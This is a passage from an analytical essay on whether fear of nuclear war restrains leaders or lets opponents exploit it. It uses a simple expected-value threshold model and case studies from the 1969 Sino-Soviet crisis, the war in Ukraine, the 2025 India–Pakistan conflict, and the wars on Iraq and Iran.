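A leader who would gain 10 if the opponent yields and lose 90 if it doesn't will strike only if the chance of yielding is above 90%. If the loss is 30, the chance only has to be above 75%. If fear raises the opponent's chance of yielding from 50% to 80%, the leader facing a loss of 30 will strike, but the leader facing a loss of 90 will still hold back.

The table gives the expected result of a strike in each case:

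| | Opponent less afraid (*q* = 50%) | Opponent more afraid (*q* = 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader less afraid (*C* = 30)** | −10 | +2 |
| **Leader more afraid (*C* = 90)** | −40 | −10 |

The strike looks worthwhile only when the opponent becomes more afraid and the leader does not. If both become more afraid, the leader holds back, but the strike looks no worse than when neither was more afraid. Shared fear would restrain the leader more if it increased *C* further. If *C* rose to 500, for example, the chance of the opponent yielding would have to be above 98% for the strike to look worthwhile.

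Keay and Peters point out that leaders also consider what they would lose by doing nothing, which this version of the model sets at zero. A leader who expected to lose 20 by doing nothing would prefer a strike with an expected result of −10, and would hold back in only one of the four cases, the one where the result is −40. Desperation could therefore lead to a strike even if the opponent was not particularly afraid.

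Karaganov's essay does not fit the argument neatly, because he thinks the West is not afraid enough. "That fear needs to be revived," he wrote. According to The Japan Times (2023), two other prominent Russian analysts, Fyodor Lukyanov and Dmitri Trenin, had complained in September 2022 that the West seemed to have lost its fear of Russia's weapons, and discussed how to restore it. Karaganov found a strike tempting because he expected the West, which seemed calm, to panic after one. A public that dismisses nuclear threats may therefore be in danger too.

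A reply in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs* disputed Karaganov's assumption that the West would give in. In its scenario, Russia hits military sites in Poland with one or more tactical nuclear weapons. NATO might not retaliate immediately, but its restraint would make it easier to isolate Russia. Neutral countries would have to take sides, more weapons would flow to Ukraine, and Poland would have strong reasons to enter the war. Russia would then have to accept a worse position or fire a dozen more tactical weapons, and the war could escalate to strategic ones. In the model, all of this increases *C*, which includes the harm an opponent could do without nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment published a similar criticism in July 2023, saying Karaganov had offered only "contentious claims" that the West would back down.

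Fear could also make an opponent more dangerous. In *Deterrence Theory*, a draft book chapter, Wilson argues that people often respond to threats with emotion instead of calculation, so a frightened leader might strike first. He cites President Nixon, whose attempts in 1969 to seem unpredictable and dangerous won no significant concessions from North Vietnam.

During Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the arms control expert Michael Krepon warned in *The Use and Misuse of Nuclear Fear* that leaders would probably make more nuclear threats if such threats succeeded. He also worried that his own side's alarm about nuclear war might help Vladimir Putin, who wanted NATO to back off.

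### When only one side is afraid

The model may help to explain a remark by Manvendra Dubey, a climate scientist at Los Alamos. In September 2023 he told the National Academies committee on nuclear war that nuclear winter had implications for national security. According to Ross, he said that the "fear of not using" the weapons was "skewed", because the United States was "science-driven" and other nations were not. He was speaking off the cuff and his meaning is far from clear, but he may have meant that research on nuclear winter would frighten Americans but not their rivals, who could then exploit the difference.

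Ross takes the remark as an argument that the United States should ignore self-assured destruction because its adversaries will. He replies that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did, and that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the United Nations study of nuclear war. The United States abstained. A vote for a study is weak evidence of what leaders fear, but it counts against the idea that only Americans pay attention to the science.

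Even if Dubey was right about the imbalance, that would not mean American scientists should play down the danger. They could instead try to persuade Russian and Chinese officials of it, much as J. J. Gertler wanted to persuade the Soviet Union in 1985. In the model, that would raise the leader's *C* without making the opponent less afraid.

### Believing that the bomb wins wars

A leader might also overrate what a single strike would achieve. Someone who thinks the bomb alone made Japan surrender could expect another enemy to give up just as quickly, and so overestimate *q*. Nobody seems to have made this argument directly, but it follows from Wilson's work on the bomb's supposed power to end wars.

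Wilson argues that civilian deaths rarely make wartime leaders give in. Stalin let people starve in Leningrad, and Chiang Kai-shek drowned his own civilians. Wilson also quotes Robert Jervis's remark that nobody could have coerced Pol Pot, the Cambodian dictator, by threatening to destroy his cities.

Declassified American studies reached similarly discouraging conclusions about smaller strikes on military targets. The strategist Jeffrey Michaels describes several of them in Engelsberg Ideas' *Breaking the nuclear taboo*. In 1966 the CIA expected the Vietnam War to continue even if the United States used nuclear weapons. It also expected that NATO would be "badly shaken" and that the Soviet Union would gain propaganda benefits. A year later JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, doubted that the military advantages would be large enough to end the war.

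These studies suggest that officials who look closely at a nuclear strike often find that it would not solve their problem. But governments can still build nuclear weapons for doubtful purposes. In 2015 General Khalid Kidwai, who used to run Pakistan's nuclear planning, justified its short-range nuclear weapons with a scenario in which India attacks with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, thinks it highly implausible that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons so early, because it has large conventional forces. India also has good reason not to invade a hostile country of 240 million people. Kidwai was presumably trying to deter India, but a commander who took the scenario literally might use a nuclear weapon unnecessarily.

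Exaggerating the bomb's power also discourages its use, because it makes retaliation look worse. A leader who believes the bomb wins wars is therefore most tempted to use it against an opponent who cannot retaliate.

### No plan for stopping

In *Breaking the nuclear taboo*, Michaels separates "nuclear war", which brings to mind millions of dead, from "nuclear use in war", such as a few weapons fired at troops or a demonstration in a remote area. Films such as *The Day After* and *Threads* move quickly from limited use to nuclear war. Michaels thinks they make planning for the aftermath seem pointless, since nobody would be left to carry out the plans. If a leader used one or two weapons, governments might find it harder to prevent further use because they would have no proposals ready.

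Quester (2005), in *If the Nuclear Taboo Gets Broken*, found that few people had studied what might follow a first use of nuclear weapons. In the two extreme cases he describes, both sides might be so shocked by one explosion that they agreed to a truce, or they might keep firing until one of them ran out of weapons or cities. Awe of nuclear weapons has helped prevent their use since 1945, which makes a truce plausible. But the First World War supports the other extreme, because nobody could arrange a ceasefire once the slaughter had begun.

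Believing that escalation is inevitable could help cause it. Keay and Peters cite a theorist who thinks a nuclear war could stay limited if both sides believed it could, wanted it to, and saw evidence that the other side wanted the same. A leader who thinks any nuclear use would end the world does not meet the first condition, and has little reason to hold back the rest of the arsenal. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1958 that success in a limited war required persuading the opponent that its national survival was not at stake.

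However, the same belief discourages leaders from using nuclear weapons first. Keay and Peters quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who doubted that a small nuclear war would necessarily become a large one. He added that nobody who expected a small war to grow would start with one, because that would waste "the opportunity to start the big war on your own terms".

Planning for limited war could therefore make escalation less likely but first use more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance of first use in a decade and an 80% chance that it leads to full-scale war. The risk of full-scale war is then 0.8%. If planning halves the chance of escalation, the risk drops to 0.4%. But if planning also triples the chance of first use, the risk rises to 1.2%, and limited strikes become more likely too. If planning halves the chance of escalation, it reduces the risk of full-scale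 war only if it less than doubles the chance of first use.

The effect surely depends on the type of plan. A plan to win a limited nuclear war makes starting one more attractive. Plans to arrange a ceasefire or help the victims would do so much less, and a plan to punish whoever broke the taboo could discourage anyone from doing so. Quester expected people to accuse him of eroding the stigma against nuclear weapons. He answered that states could help deter their use by preparing better for it.

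Some military planners do prepare for ways to stop a nuclear war after it starts. According to Keay and Peters, American plans for responding to a limited nuclear attack have to include ways of making a larger attack less likely, and Russian and Chinese strategists also write about controlling escalation. Michaels mainly criticizes experts on arms control and nuclear policy, who he thinks have shown little interest in preparing proposals for the days after a first use. The military plans may not work, though. Keay and Peters concede that nuclear-armed states have never fought a limited nuclear war with each other, so all conclusions about one are provisional.

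### Attacking before a rival is ready

Fear of a rival's bomb can lead to preventive war, which is fought before the danger has arrived. John Mueller makes this argument about Iraq in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters* (Issues in Science and Technology). He estimates that the sanctions on Iraq and the war that followed each probably killed more people than the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. His *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Foreign Affairs) claims more broadly that excessive worry about nuclear weapons has distorted foreign policy for generations. The science writer John Horgan thinks people fear the weapons too little, but in *Are We Too Afraid of Nuclear Weapons?* (Scientific American) he agrees that fear of nuclear war led to the arms race and the invasion of Iraq.

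Nobody used a nuclear weapon in Iraq, though, so the case does not show that fear leads to nuclear use. Such a war could lead to nuclear use if the country under attack already had a few weapons and fired them before it lost them, or if other governments decided that they needed the bomb to avoid being invaded.

Fear of an imminent attack is more directly dangerous. Keay and Peters give the example of the American B-2 bomber, which can carry conventional or nuclear weapons. During a conventional war, Russia or China might mistake B-2 raids for the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces, and use those forces first.

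Experts may encourage such fears. Michaels's *Politically unthinkable?* examines American Cold War debates about a Soviet first strike. He argues that analysts who write such scenarios work out what weapons could do but assume that a leader has decided to use them. This makes it easy to mistake an enemy's abilities for its intentions. In Scientific American's *The Risks of Nuclear Weapons*, an exchange with Horgan, Mueller calls this "the grand mistake of the cold war".

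The belief that nuclear war would cause human extinction would discourage both kinds of attack, because even a successful one would be suicidal. Attacking makes sense only to someone who finds a rival's weapons intolerable but expects to survive a war fought to remove them.

### When the world does not end

If people reject nuclear weapons because they expect any use to end the world, a limited strike that didn't end it could weaken the taboo. Karaganov expected this, writing that "successful" use would break the idea that it must lead to "a global nuclear Armageddon". Martin described a similar danger in 1982. In his scenario, nuclear weapons kill a few hundred thousand people in the Middle East, no effective sanctions follow, and another such war becomes likely.

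Seeing one nuclear strike stay limited could greatly lower an unsure person's estimate of the chance of escalation. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that nuclear use leads to full-scale war 95% of the time or 20% of the time. Their overall estimate of the chance of escalation is 57.5%. A strike is 16 times as likely to stay limited if the 20% figure is right (80% against 5%), so after seeing one that does, they should lower their estimate to about 24%. Someone who had been confident in the 20% figure from the start would hardly change their estimate.

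Fitzpatrick (2009), in *The World After*, doubts that a single use of nuclear weapons would destroy the taboo against using them. Saddam Hussein used chemical weapons against Iran and Iraqi Kurds, and the world's first response was weak, but other countries did not conclude that chemical weapons were acceptable. Syria's government has since used sarin, a nerve agent, so the norm has not stopped everyone, though most governments still condemn such attacks. Fitzpatrick expects that after nuclear use, some governments would rely more on nuclear weapons or try to acquire them, while many people would demand their abolition.

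The CIA also predicted mixed reactions. In a 1966 study, it expected "widespread and fundamental revulsion" if the United States used nuclear weapons in Vietnam, along with pressure for disarmament, but also some further spread of nuclear weapons. In 1971 it thought that if the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons against China, the United States would be more inclined to use them in Vietnam. Michaels wonders whether the outcry after a limited strike would fade within weeks or months.

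Whether the taboo survived a nuclear explosion would depend largely on why people had rejected the weapons. A bomb that killed 100,000 people in a city would disprove the claim that any use ends the world, but it would also remind people how horrific the weapons are, so the taboo could survive or even grow stronger. An explosion over empty sea might weaken the taboo more, because it would disprove the same claim without killing anyone. People who reject nuclear use because they fear setting a precedent could also change their minds, since someone else would already have set it.

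Earlier predictions about aerial bombing failed in this way. In a 1984 article, Martin describes how British planners in the 1930s used the few air raids of the First World War to estimate casualties from future bombing, and how others predicted that bombing would obliterate civilisation. The Second World War showed that the planners' estimates were much too high. Fear of bombing did not prevent the war or stop either side from bombing cities. Nobody can tell whether the bombing would have been more restrained with more accurate predictions.

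### Should people correct the exaggeration?

Even if all these dangers are real, exaggeration might restrain more leaders than it tempts, in which case correcting it would make nuclear use more likely. Fair Observer's *Exaggerating the Nuclear Threat* (2017) accepts that exaggeration makes people less likely to use the weapons, but argues that living with them safely requires honesty about the risks. Horgan told Mueller that he disagreed with Mueller's "rhetorical strategy" rather than his facts. Horgan thought people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons should not dwell on how often others had overstated their effects.

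The climate scientist Barrie Pittock, in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984), gave a stronger defence of talking about extinction. He argued that most people already felt helpless and would act only if they felt personally threatened and had some hope. He also thought the possibility of extinction made the risks of relying on nuclear deterrence unacceptable.

Others doubt that frightening people has the effect campaigners want. Martin cited experiments on smoking in which strong warnings sometimes changed behaviour less than mild ones. In a reply to Pittock, Martin added that people with different values can draw different political conclusions from the same facts. Mueller argues that people who hear how powerful nuclear weapons are want to have a lot of them. Krepon thinks public alarm helped to end nuclear tests in the atmosphere and to bring about arms treaties in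 the 1980s, but that it can also lead to despair. None of these writers measured how many leaders exaggeration had restrained or tempted, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure this.

The threshold model suggests that correcting the belief in extinction would reduce restraint only slightly. Suppose a leader could gain 10 from a strike and fears a loss of 1,000. The strike is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent yields is above 99%. If the leader learns that the loss would be half as bad, the threshold is still 98%.

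Telling a leader that a small strike would probably stay small could be much more dangerous. It might reduce the feared loss from 90 to 30, which would lower the threshold from 90% to 75%. Fortunately, this claim is separate from the claim that even a full-scale war would leave survivors. There is fairly good evidence that some people would survive, but nobody knows whether a limited nuclear war between nuclear-armed states would stay limited.

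Michaels gives three reasons why leaders hold back from using nuclear weapons, and fear of nuclear consequences is only one of them. Leaders also worry about their reputations, sanctions and conventional retaliation, and they often see nuclear weapons as the wrong tool for their political goals. He finds little evidence that any leader since 1945 has considered nuclear use an attractive option. He may overstate this, given how openly American officials discussed using nuclear weapons in the 1950s, but his finding suggests that much of leaders' restraint would remain if they had a more accurate view of the danger.

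Leaving the exaggeration uncorrected also does harm, because campaigners who say that nuclear war would kill everyone make it easier for critics to dismiss their much better supported warnings about famine. Krepon complains that arms controllers lose their audience if they raise too many false alarms, while strategists who call for more weapons can treat every year without a nuclear war as proof that they were right. Martin thought there was no need to exaggerate, because the likely effects were already bad enough to justify the greatest efforts to prevent a war.

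People who expect everyone to die also have no reason to prepare. Martin argued that the peace movement dismissed civil defence partly because examining it realistically would undermine the belief in total annihilation. Shelters and plans for sharing food could save many lives, especially after a smaller war. Preparations might make leaders overconfident, but a country with good shelters and food stores would still suffer terribly in a full-scale war.

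People who correct exaggerations can also make mistakes. In 1982 Martin estimated that a major nuclear war would kill 400 to 450 million people directly, and that starvation and disease might kill up to several hundred million more. He thought about nine-tenths of the world's population would survive, most of them physically unaffected. He wrote this a year before the first nuclear winter study, and did not foresee famine on the scale that later research describes. He was probably right that nuclear war would not cause extinction, but he may have underestimated the deaths by billions. Pittock made the opposite mistake when he wrote that smoke would probably keep the tropics below freezing for months.

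## What does the record of nuclear threats show?

Past crises are poor tests of whether fear of nuclear war restrains leaders or gives them something to exploit. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so no crisis since then shows what pushes a leader to use one. Threats that leaders were too frightened to make are missing from the record. Leaders rarely record their private beliefs, and a government that backs down usually has several reasons.

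The cases can still show who threatened what and what the target did next. If both sides avoided steps that would have helped them win, fear probably restrained both. If a government gave something up because of a threat its opponent was unlikely to carry out, the opponent exploited that government's fear. Some crises fit neither description.

### Telling a serious threat from talk

The broadcaster Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks only one of them was serious. He sorts attempts to frighten an opponent into four types:

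| | Less grave | More grave |
|---|---|---|
| **Words** | Allusion: a reminder that a country has nuclear weapons and what they could do | Expressed threat: a warning that it may use them soon unless the opponent meets a demand |
| **Actions** | Gesture: a change in nuclear forces that others are meant to notice | Preparation: steps towards an actual launch |

Perkovich judges threatening words by whether they came from the leader who can order a launch, whether they include a clear demand, whether the country's losses meet its own conditions for nuclear use, and whether it has to act immediately. He judges actions by whether they are secret, hard to detect and rare, whether they involve nuclear weapons, and whether they look more like preparing an attack than protecting the country's own forces. The more often the answer is yes, the graver the threat. Secrecy counts because a country would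 want to hide its preparations for a strike but would let them be seen if it wanted to frighten people.

Outsiders can usually recognise bluster but may miss the most dangerous steps, which only intelligence agencies might see. Perkovich judges only what the sender meant, not whether the threat worked.

### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In March 1969, Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their river border. These were the first direct clashes between countries with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on higher alert for several days. In September, Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear forces were aimed at China's nuclear facilities and that the world would learn of a strike only afterwards. He added that there were "no noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow.

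Louis published his warning and could not order a launch. Perkovich cites a study by Michael Gerson, who found no evidence that Moscow had seriously considered a nuclear strike. Gerson thought Moscow wanted to push China into negotiating. China started border talks in October, so the Soviet Union seems to have exploited Chinese fear, though it gained no territory.

The threats also made China more suspicious. When the two countries' premiers met at Beijing airport in September, Chinese leaders feared that the Soviet peace offer was cover for a surprise invasion. In October they left Beijing and put their armed forces on alert. If Moscow had mistaken that alert for preparations to attack, its attempt to frighten China into talking could have started a war.

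President Nixon's secret nuclear alert that October fits neither description. It was one of his failed attempts to seem dangerous during the Vietnam War. He aimed it at Soviet leaders, but it seems to have had no effect on them.

### Ukraine: the autumn of 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, President Putin warned anyone who stood in its way of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Three days later he announced a "special mode of combat duty" for Russia's nuclear forces, a phrase that specialists on those forces did not recognise. Perkovich classes this as an allusion and a gesture. NATO sent no troops to fight, but Russia's arsenal had restrained President Biden before Putin made either statement: he had ruled out sending American troops before the invasion because he wanted to avoid a nuclear war.

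The one threat Perkovich considers serious came in September 2022, as Ukraine was driving back Russian forces. Putin said Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" to defend its territory, and added, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told Biden there was up to a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its control of Crimea was in doubt.

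In *Russian nuclear intimidation*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Giles (2023) was much less worried. He argued that Putin's speech contained nothing new. He even found some reassurance in reports that Russian commanders had discussed using nuclear weapons, because they had evidently rejected the idea.

Giles wrote before journalists reported the 50% estimate, and his reasoning doesn't rule it out. The commanders may have rejected nuclear use only because the disaster they feared never happened. Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson in November without a rout, and it kept Crimea. The conditions attached to the estimate were never met, so nobody can tell whether it was right. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, urges caution about such judgements, citing a study of almost 1,900 national security officials from NATO and partner countries. When they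 said they were 100% certain of something, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Several things could have held Putin back. American officials warned him publicly and privately of "catastrophic" consequences. China opposed any use of nuclear weapons, and G20 leaders declared in November that using or threatening to use them was "inadmissible". Perkovich notes that Putin mentioned the condemnation Russia would face, which suggests that the nuclear taboo had some effect. Biden said in October that he did not think anyone could easily use a tactical nuclear weapon and "not end up with Armageddon", but there is no reliable record of whether Putin agreed.

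### Did alarm hold back aid to Ukraine?

Giles mainly argues that Russia's threats worked even though they were implausible. Western leaders openly cited fear of escalation as a reason to withhold weapons. In April 2022 the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said he was doing everything to avoid an escalation that could lead to a third world war, because "there can be no nuclear war". Giles thinks that each such statement taught Moscow that threats work, and that the delays in sending weapons denied Ukraine what it needed to win.

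Roy Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, reviewed three years of statements by the governments involved. The table combines his record with Giles's:

| Western step | Russian warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range ATACMS missiles | The United States might "get involved in a military conflict" | The US allowed strikes on Crimea with them in early 2024 and on Russia in late 2024 |
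| Storm Shadow cruise missiles | Russia would have to push the threat further from its borders | Britain supplied them in May 2023 |
| F-16 fighter aircraft | "An unacceptable escalation" | The US dropped its objections in mid-2023 |
| Use of American rockets just inside Russia | "Fatal consequences" | The US allowed it in 2024, after Russia stepped up attacks near Kharkiv |
| Taurus cruise missiles | Russia would have a right to strike German factories | Scholz never supplied them |
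| Western troops in Ukraine | Nuclear conflict and the "destruction of civilisation" | President Macron of France raised the idea but found no consensus for it |

The record supports Giles on the delays. Biden insisted throughout 2022 and 2023 that he would not send rockets that could reach Russia, and Allison thinks American policy was overcautious from early 2023. But fear was not the only reason for the delays. American officials said they considered how Russia would respond, but also whether Ukraine needed a weapon, whether it could use it and whether the United States had any to spare. Britain supplied its missiles despite similar threats.

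It is less clear that Moscow learned that threats work. Giles himself reports that they lost force as Russia repeated them, and that Russian officials made fewer from late 2022, possibly under pressure from China. Moscow returned to them in 2024, when Western governments were debating whether to send troops to Ukraine and allow strikes inside Russia. It may have done so because it believed threats work, but they take so little effort that it might have tried them even if it was unsure. Chyba's longer-term worry is that China may have concluded from the war in Ukraine that nuclear threats can constrain the West.

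### The case for caution

Chyba sees the same events as deterrence working on both sides. NATO stayed out of the fighting, and Russia did not openly attack the supply routes in NATO countries that kept Ukraine armed. The United States supplied a slightly more powerful weapon or relaxed a restriction, watched for a reaction, and went further if Russia only complained. Chyba considers it an important success that Russia did not conquer Ukraine and nobody used a nuclear weapon.

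In Giles's favour, Russia did not respond to any of these steps with nuclear weapons. It did not use them even when Ukraine's own drones hit two Russian early-warning radars in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Allison notes that Russia's doctrine, read literally, could have justified a nuclear response to the attack on the radars.

Russia reacted most sharply in November 2024, after Ukraine began firing Western missiles deeper into Russia. It hit the city of Dnipro with a new nuclear-capable missile, the Oreshnik, armed with conventional warheads. Russia had notified the United States beforehand through a channel meant to reduce nuclear risks. Kyiv Post reported that the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, saw Putin's statement about the strike as further evidence that his nuclear threats were largely rhetorical.

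However, a few steps that drew no nuclear response cannot show that the risk was negligible. The table lists five that the West took: strikes with ATACMS on Crimea and then on Russia, Storm Shadows, F-16s, and rocket strikes just inside Russia. Even if each had carried a 10% chance of a nuclear response, there would have been a 59% chance that none followed. Russia may also have tolerated these steps because they were gradual. We can't know how it would have responded if the West had sent everything in the summer of 2022.

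Giles and Chyba could both be largely right. Realistic fear of a direct war restrained both sides, and Russia exploited that fear to delay weapons for Ukraine. If the West exaggerated the danger, Ukraine lost territory and lives as a result, but there is no good evidence that the exaggeration made nuclear use more likely. A leader who can gain something by threatening to use nuclear weapons has less need to use them. In June 2024 Sergei Karaganov, who had urged Russia to frighten the West with a nuclear strike, publicly pressed Putin to move faster towards one, and Putin answered that there was "no such need".

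### Threats in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, the United States was considering sending Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy head of Russia's Security Council, warned that Russia could not tell whether a Tomahawk in flight was carrying a nuclear warhead, according to Charter 97's *ISW* (2025). President Trump declined to send any that month. He mentioned the risk of escalation but also said the United States needed the missiles itself, so it is unclear how much the warning influenced his decision.

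By August 2026, peace talks had stalled and more Russian officials thought Putin might consider using tactical nuclear weapons as a last resort, according to a Bloomberg article summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports*. Bloomberg found no sign of preparations. Alexander Gabuev of the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center considered the risk extremely low, arguing that the weapons would achieve little against Ukraine's dispersed forces, that using them would have severe political consequences, and that Russia could still escalate with conventional missiles. That month the director of the CIA travelled to Moscow to warn Russia not to attack NATO countries, according to CBS News' *CIA Director John Ratcliffe warned Russia not to attack NATO*.

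Russian officials' nuclear threats grew stronger in November. Medvedev wrote that Russia had the right, and sometimes the duty, to defend itself by every means, including nuclear weapons, but that it had not yet seen a "direct necessity" to use them. According to the Ukrainian site vlasti.net (2026), the Institute for the Study of War thought he was trying to get Western governments to stop Ukraine's strikes on Russia. Three days later, the Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky accused NATO of rehearsing "a direct path to nuclear war".

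Both statements look like weak threats when judged by Perkovich's questions. Neither man can order a launch, and Medvedev said there was no immediate need for one. Three Russian missiles had landed in Poland the week before Polyansky spoke, which was more worrying than either statement.

Russia was sending Washington a calmer message. Lemon reports in *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War ‘Inching Closer’ With NATO* that Jared Kushner, one of Trump's negotiators, said in an interview released the day before Polyansky's remarks that Putin had "agreed not to use nuclear weapons". Perkovich notes that leaders can also win favour by relieving fear. Putin gives up little by making such a promise, since he could break it, and it may make Washington more willing to give him what he wants.

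The greatest danger may come if Russia starts to lose. Bloomberg reported that the only outcome worse for Putin than continuing the war would be losing it. A Ukrainian commentary, *Кремль лякає ядерною війною* (The Kremlin threatens nuclear war, 2026), counters that nuclear powers have accepted defeat before, citing France's loss of Algeria along with the familiar cases of Vietnam and Afghanistan. This is only moderately reassuring, because Crimea seems to matter more to Putin than Vietnam and Afghanistan did to the countries that lost there.

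### India and Pakistan, May 2025

After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April 2025, India attacked targets in Pakistan. The two countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. After the ceasefire, Trump said the conflict "could have been a bad nuclear war".

Perkovich cites papers by Indian and Pakistani analysts who found that neither country had made a nuclear threat in their 2025 crisis or thought the other had. He reaches the same conclusion about credible threats in the two countries' five earlier crises since 1999. At least one moment in 2025 was ambiguous, when Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons and the defence minister then denied that there was a meeting. Afterwards India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail".

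The crisis is therefore a poor example of one side exploiting the other's fear. Fear may have restrained both sides, since they stopped quickly, but they also had limited aims and were under American pressure. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, and India struck deeper into Pakistan than it had in earlier crises. If both sides expect fear of nuclear war to keep a conflict small, they may feel freer to start one, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox.

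During a crisis in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told a visiting Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence was threatened. The journalist spent several weeks looking for a publisher who would pay more for the interview, so India did not get the warning when Pakistan intended.

### Preventive war: Iraq and Iran

Fear that Iraq would build a nuclear bomb was a central part of the American case for invading it in 2003. In October 2002 President George W. Bush said the United States could not wait for final proof that might come "in the form of a mushroom cloud". In February 2003 his secretary of state, Colin Powell, gave the UN Security Council a confident account of Iraq's weapons that Chyba calls largely incorrect. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

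The US government had other motives for invading Iraq. Congress's authorisation for the war also cited terrorism, Iraq's repression of its own people and its defiance of UN resolutions. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason because everyone could agree on it. Those weapons included chemical and biological ones as well as nuclear ones. Exaggerated nuclear fear helped to justify the invasion, but some officials might have wanted to invade anyway.

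The mistake may have made allies less willing to believe American intelligence in 2022. American officials correctly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, but had to acknowledge how wrong they had been about Iraq while they tried to convince their allies. French and German intelligence officials doubted the warning, although mainly because they thought Russia would lose too much by invading.

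Nuclear fear was also only one of the stated reasons for the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Trump said Iran must never have a nuclear weapon, but he also promised to destroy its missiles and navy and urged Iranians to take over their government. American intelligence agencies had said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it was enriching uranium well beyond what power stations need. The United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The discussions that led to the 2026 war are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot say how much each reason counted.

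American interest in the programme continued after the fighting. In December 2026 the CIA's director sounded as sure about Iran as Powell had about Iraq. He said that US intelligence knew exactly what Iran was doing with the programme, according to PBS News' *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter* (2026).

Like the invasion of Iraq, the war on Iran is weak evidence about nuclear use, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use. The United States has not attacked North Korea, which does have them, even though Trump taunted its leader in 2018 by saying his own nuclear button was "much bigger". That fits the idea that nuclear weapons deter invasion, but North Korea has also been able to shell Seoul with conventional artillery since long before it had nuclear weapons.
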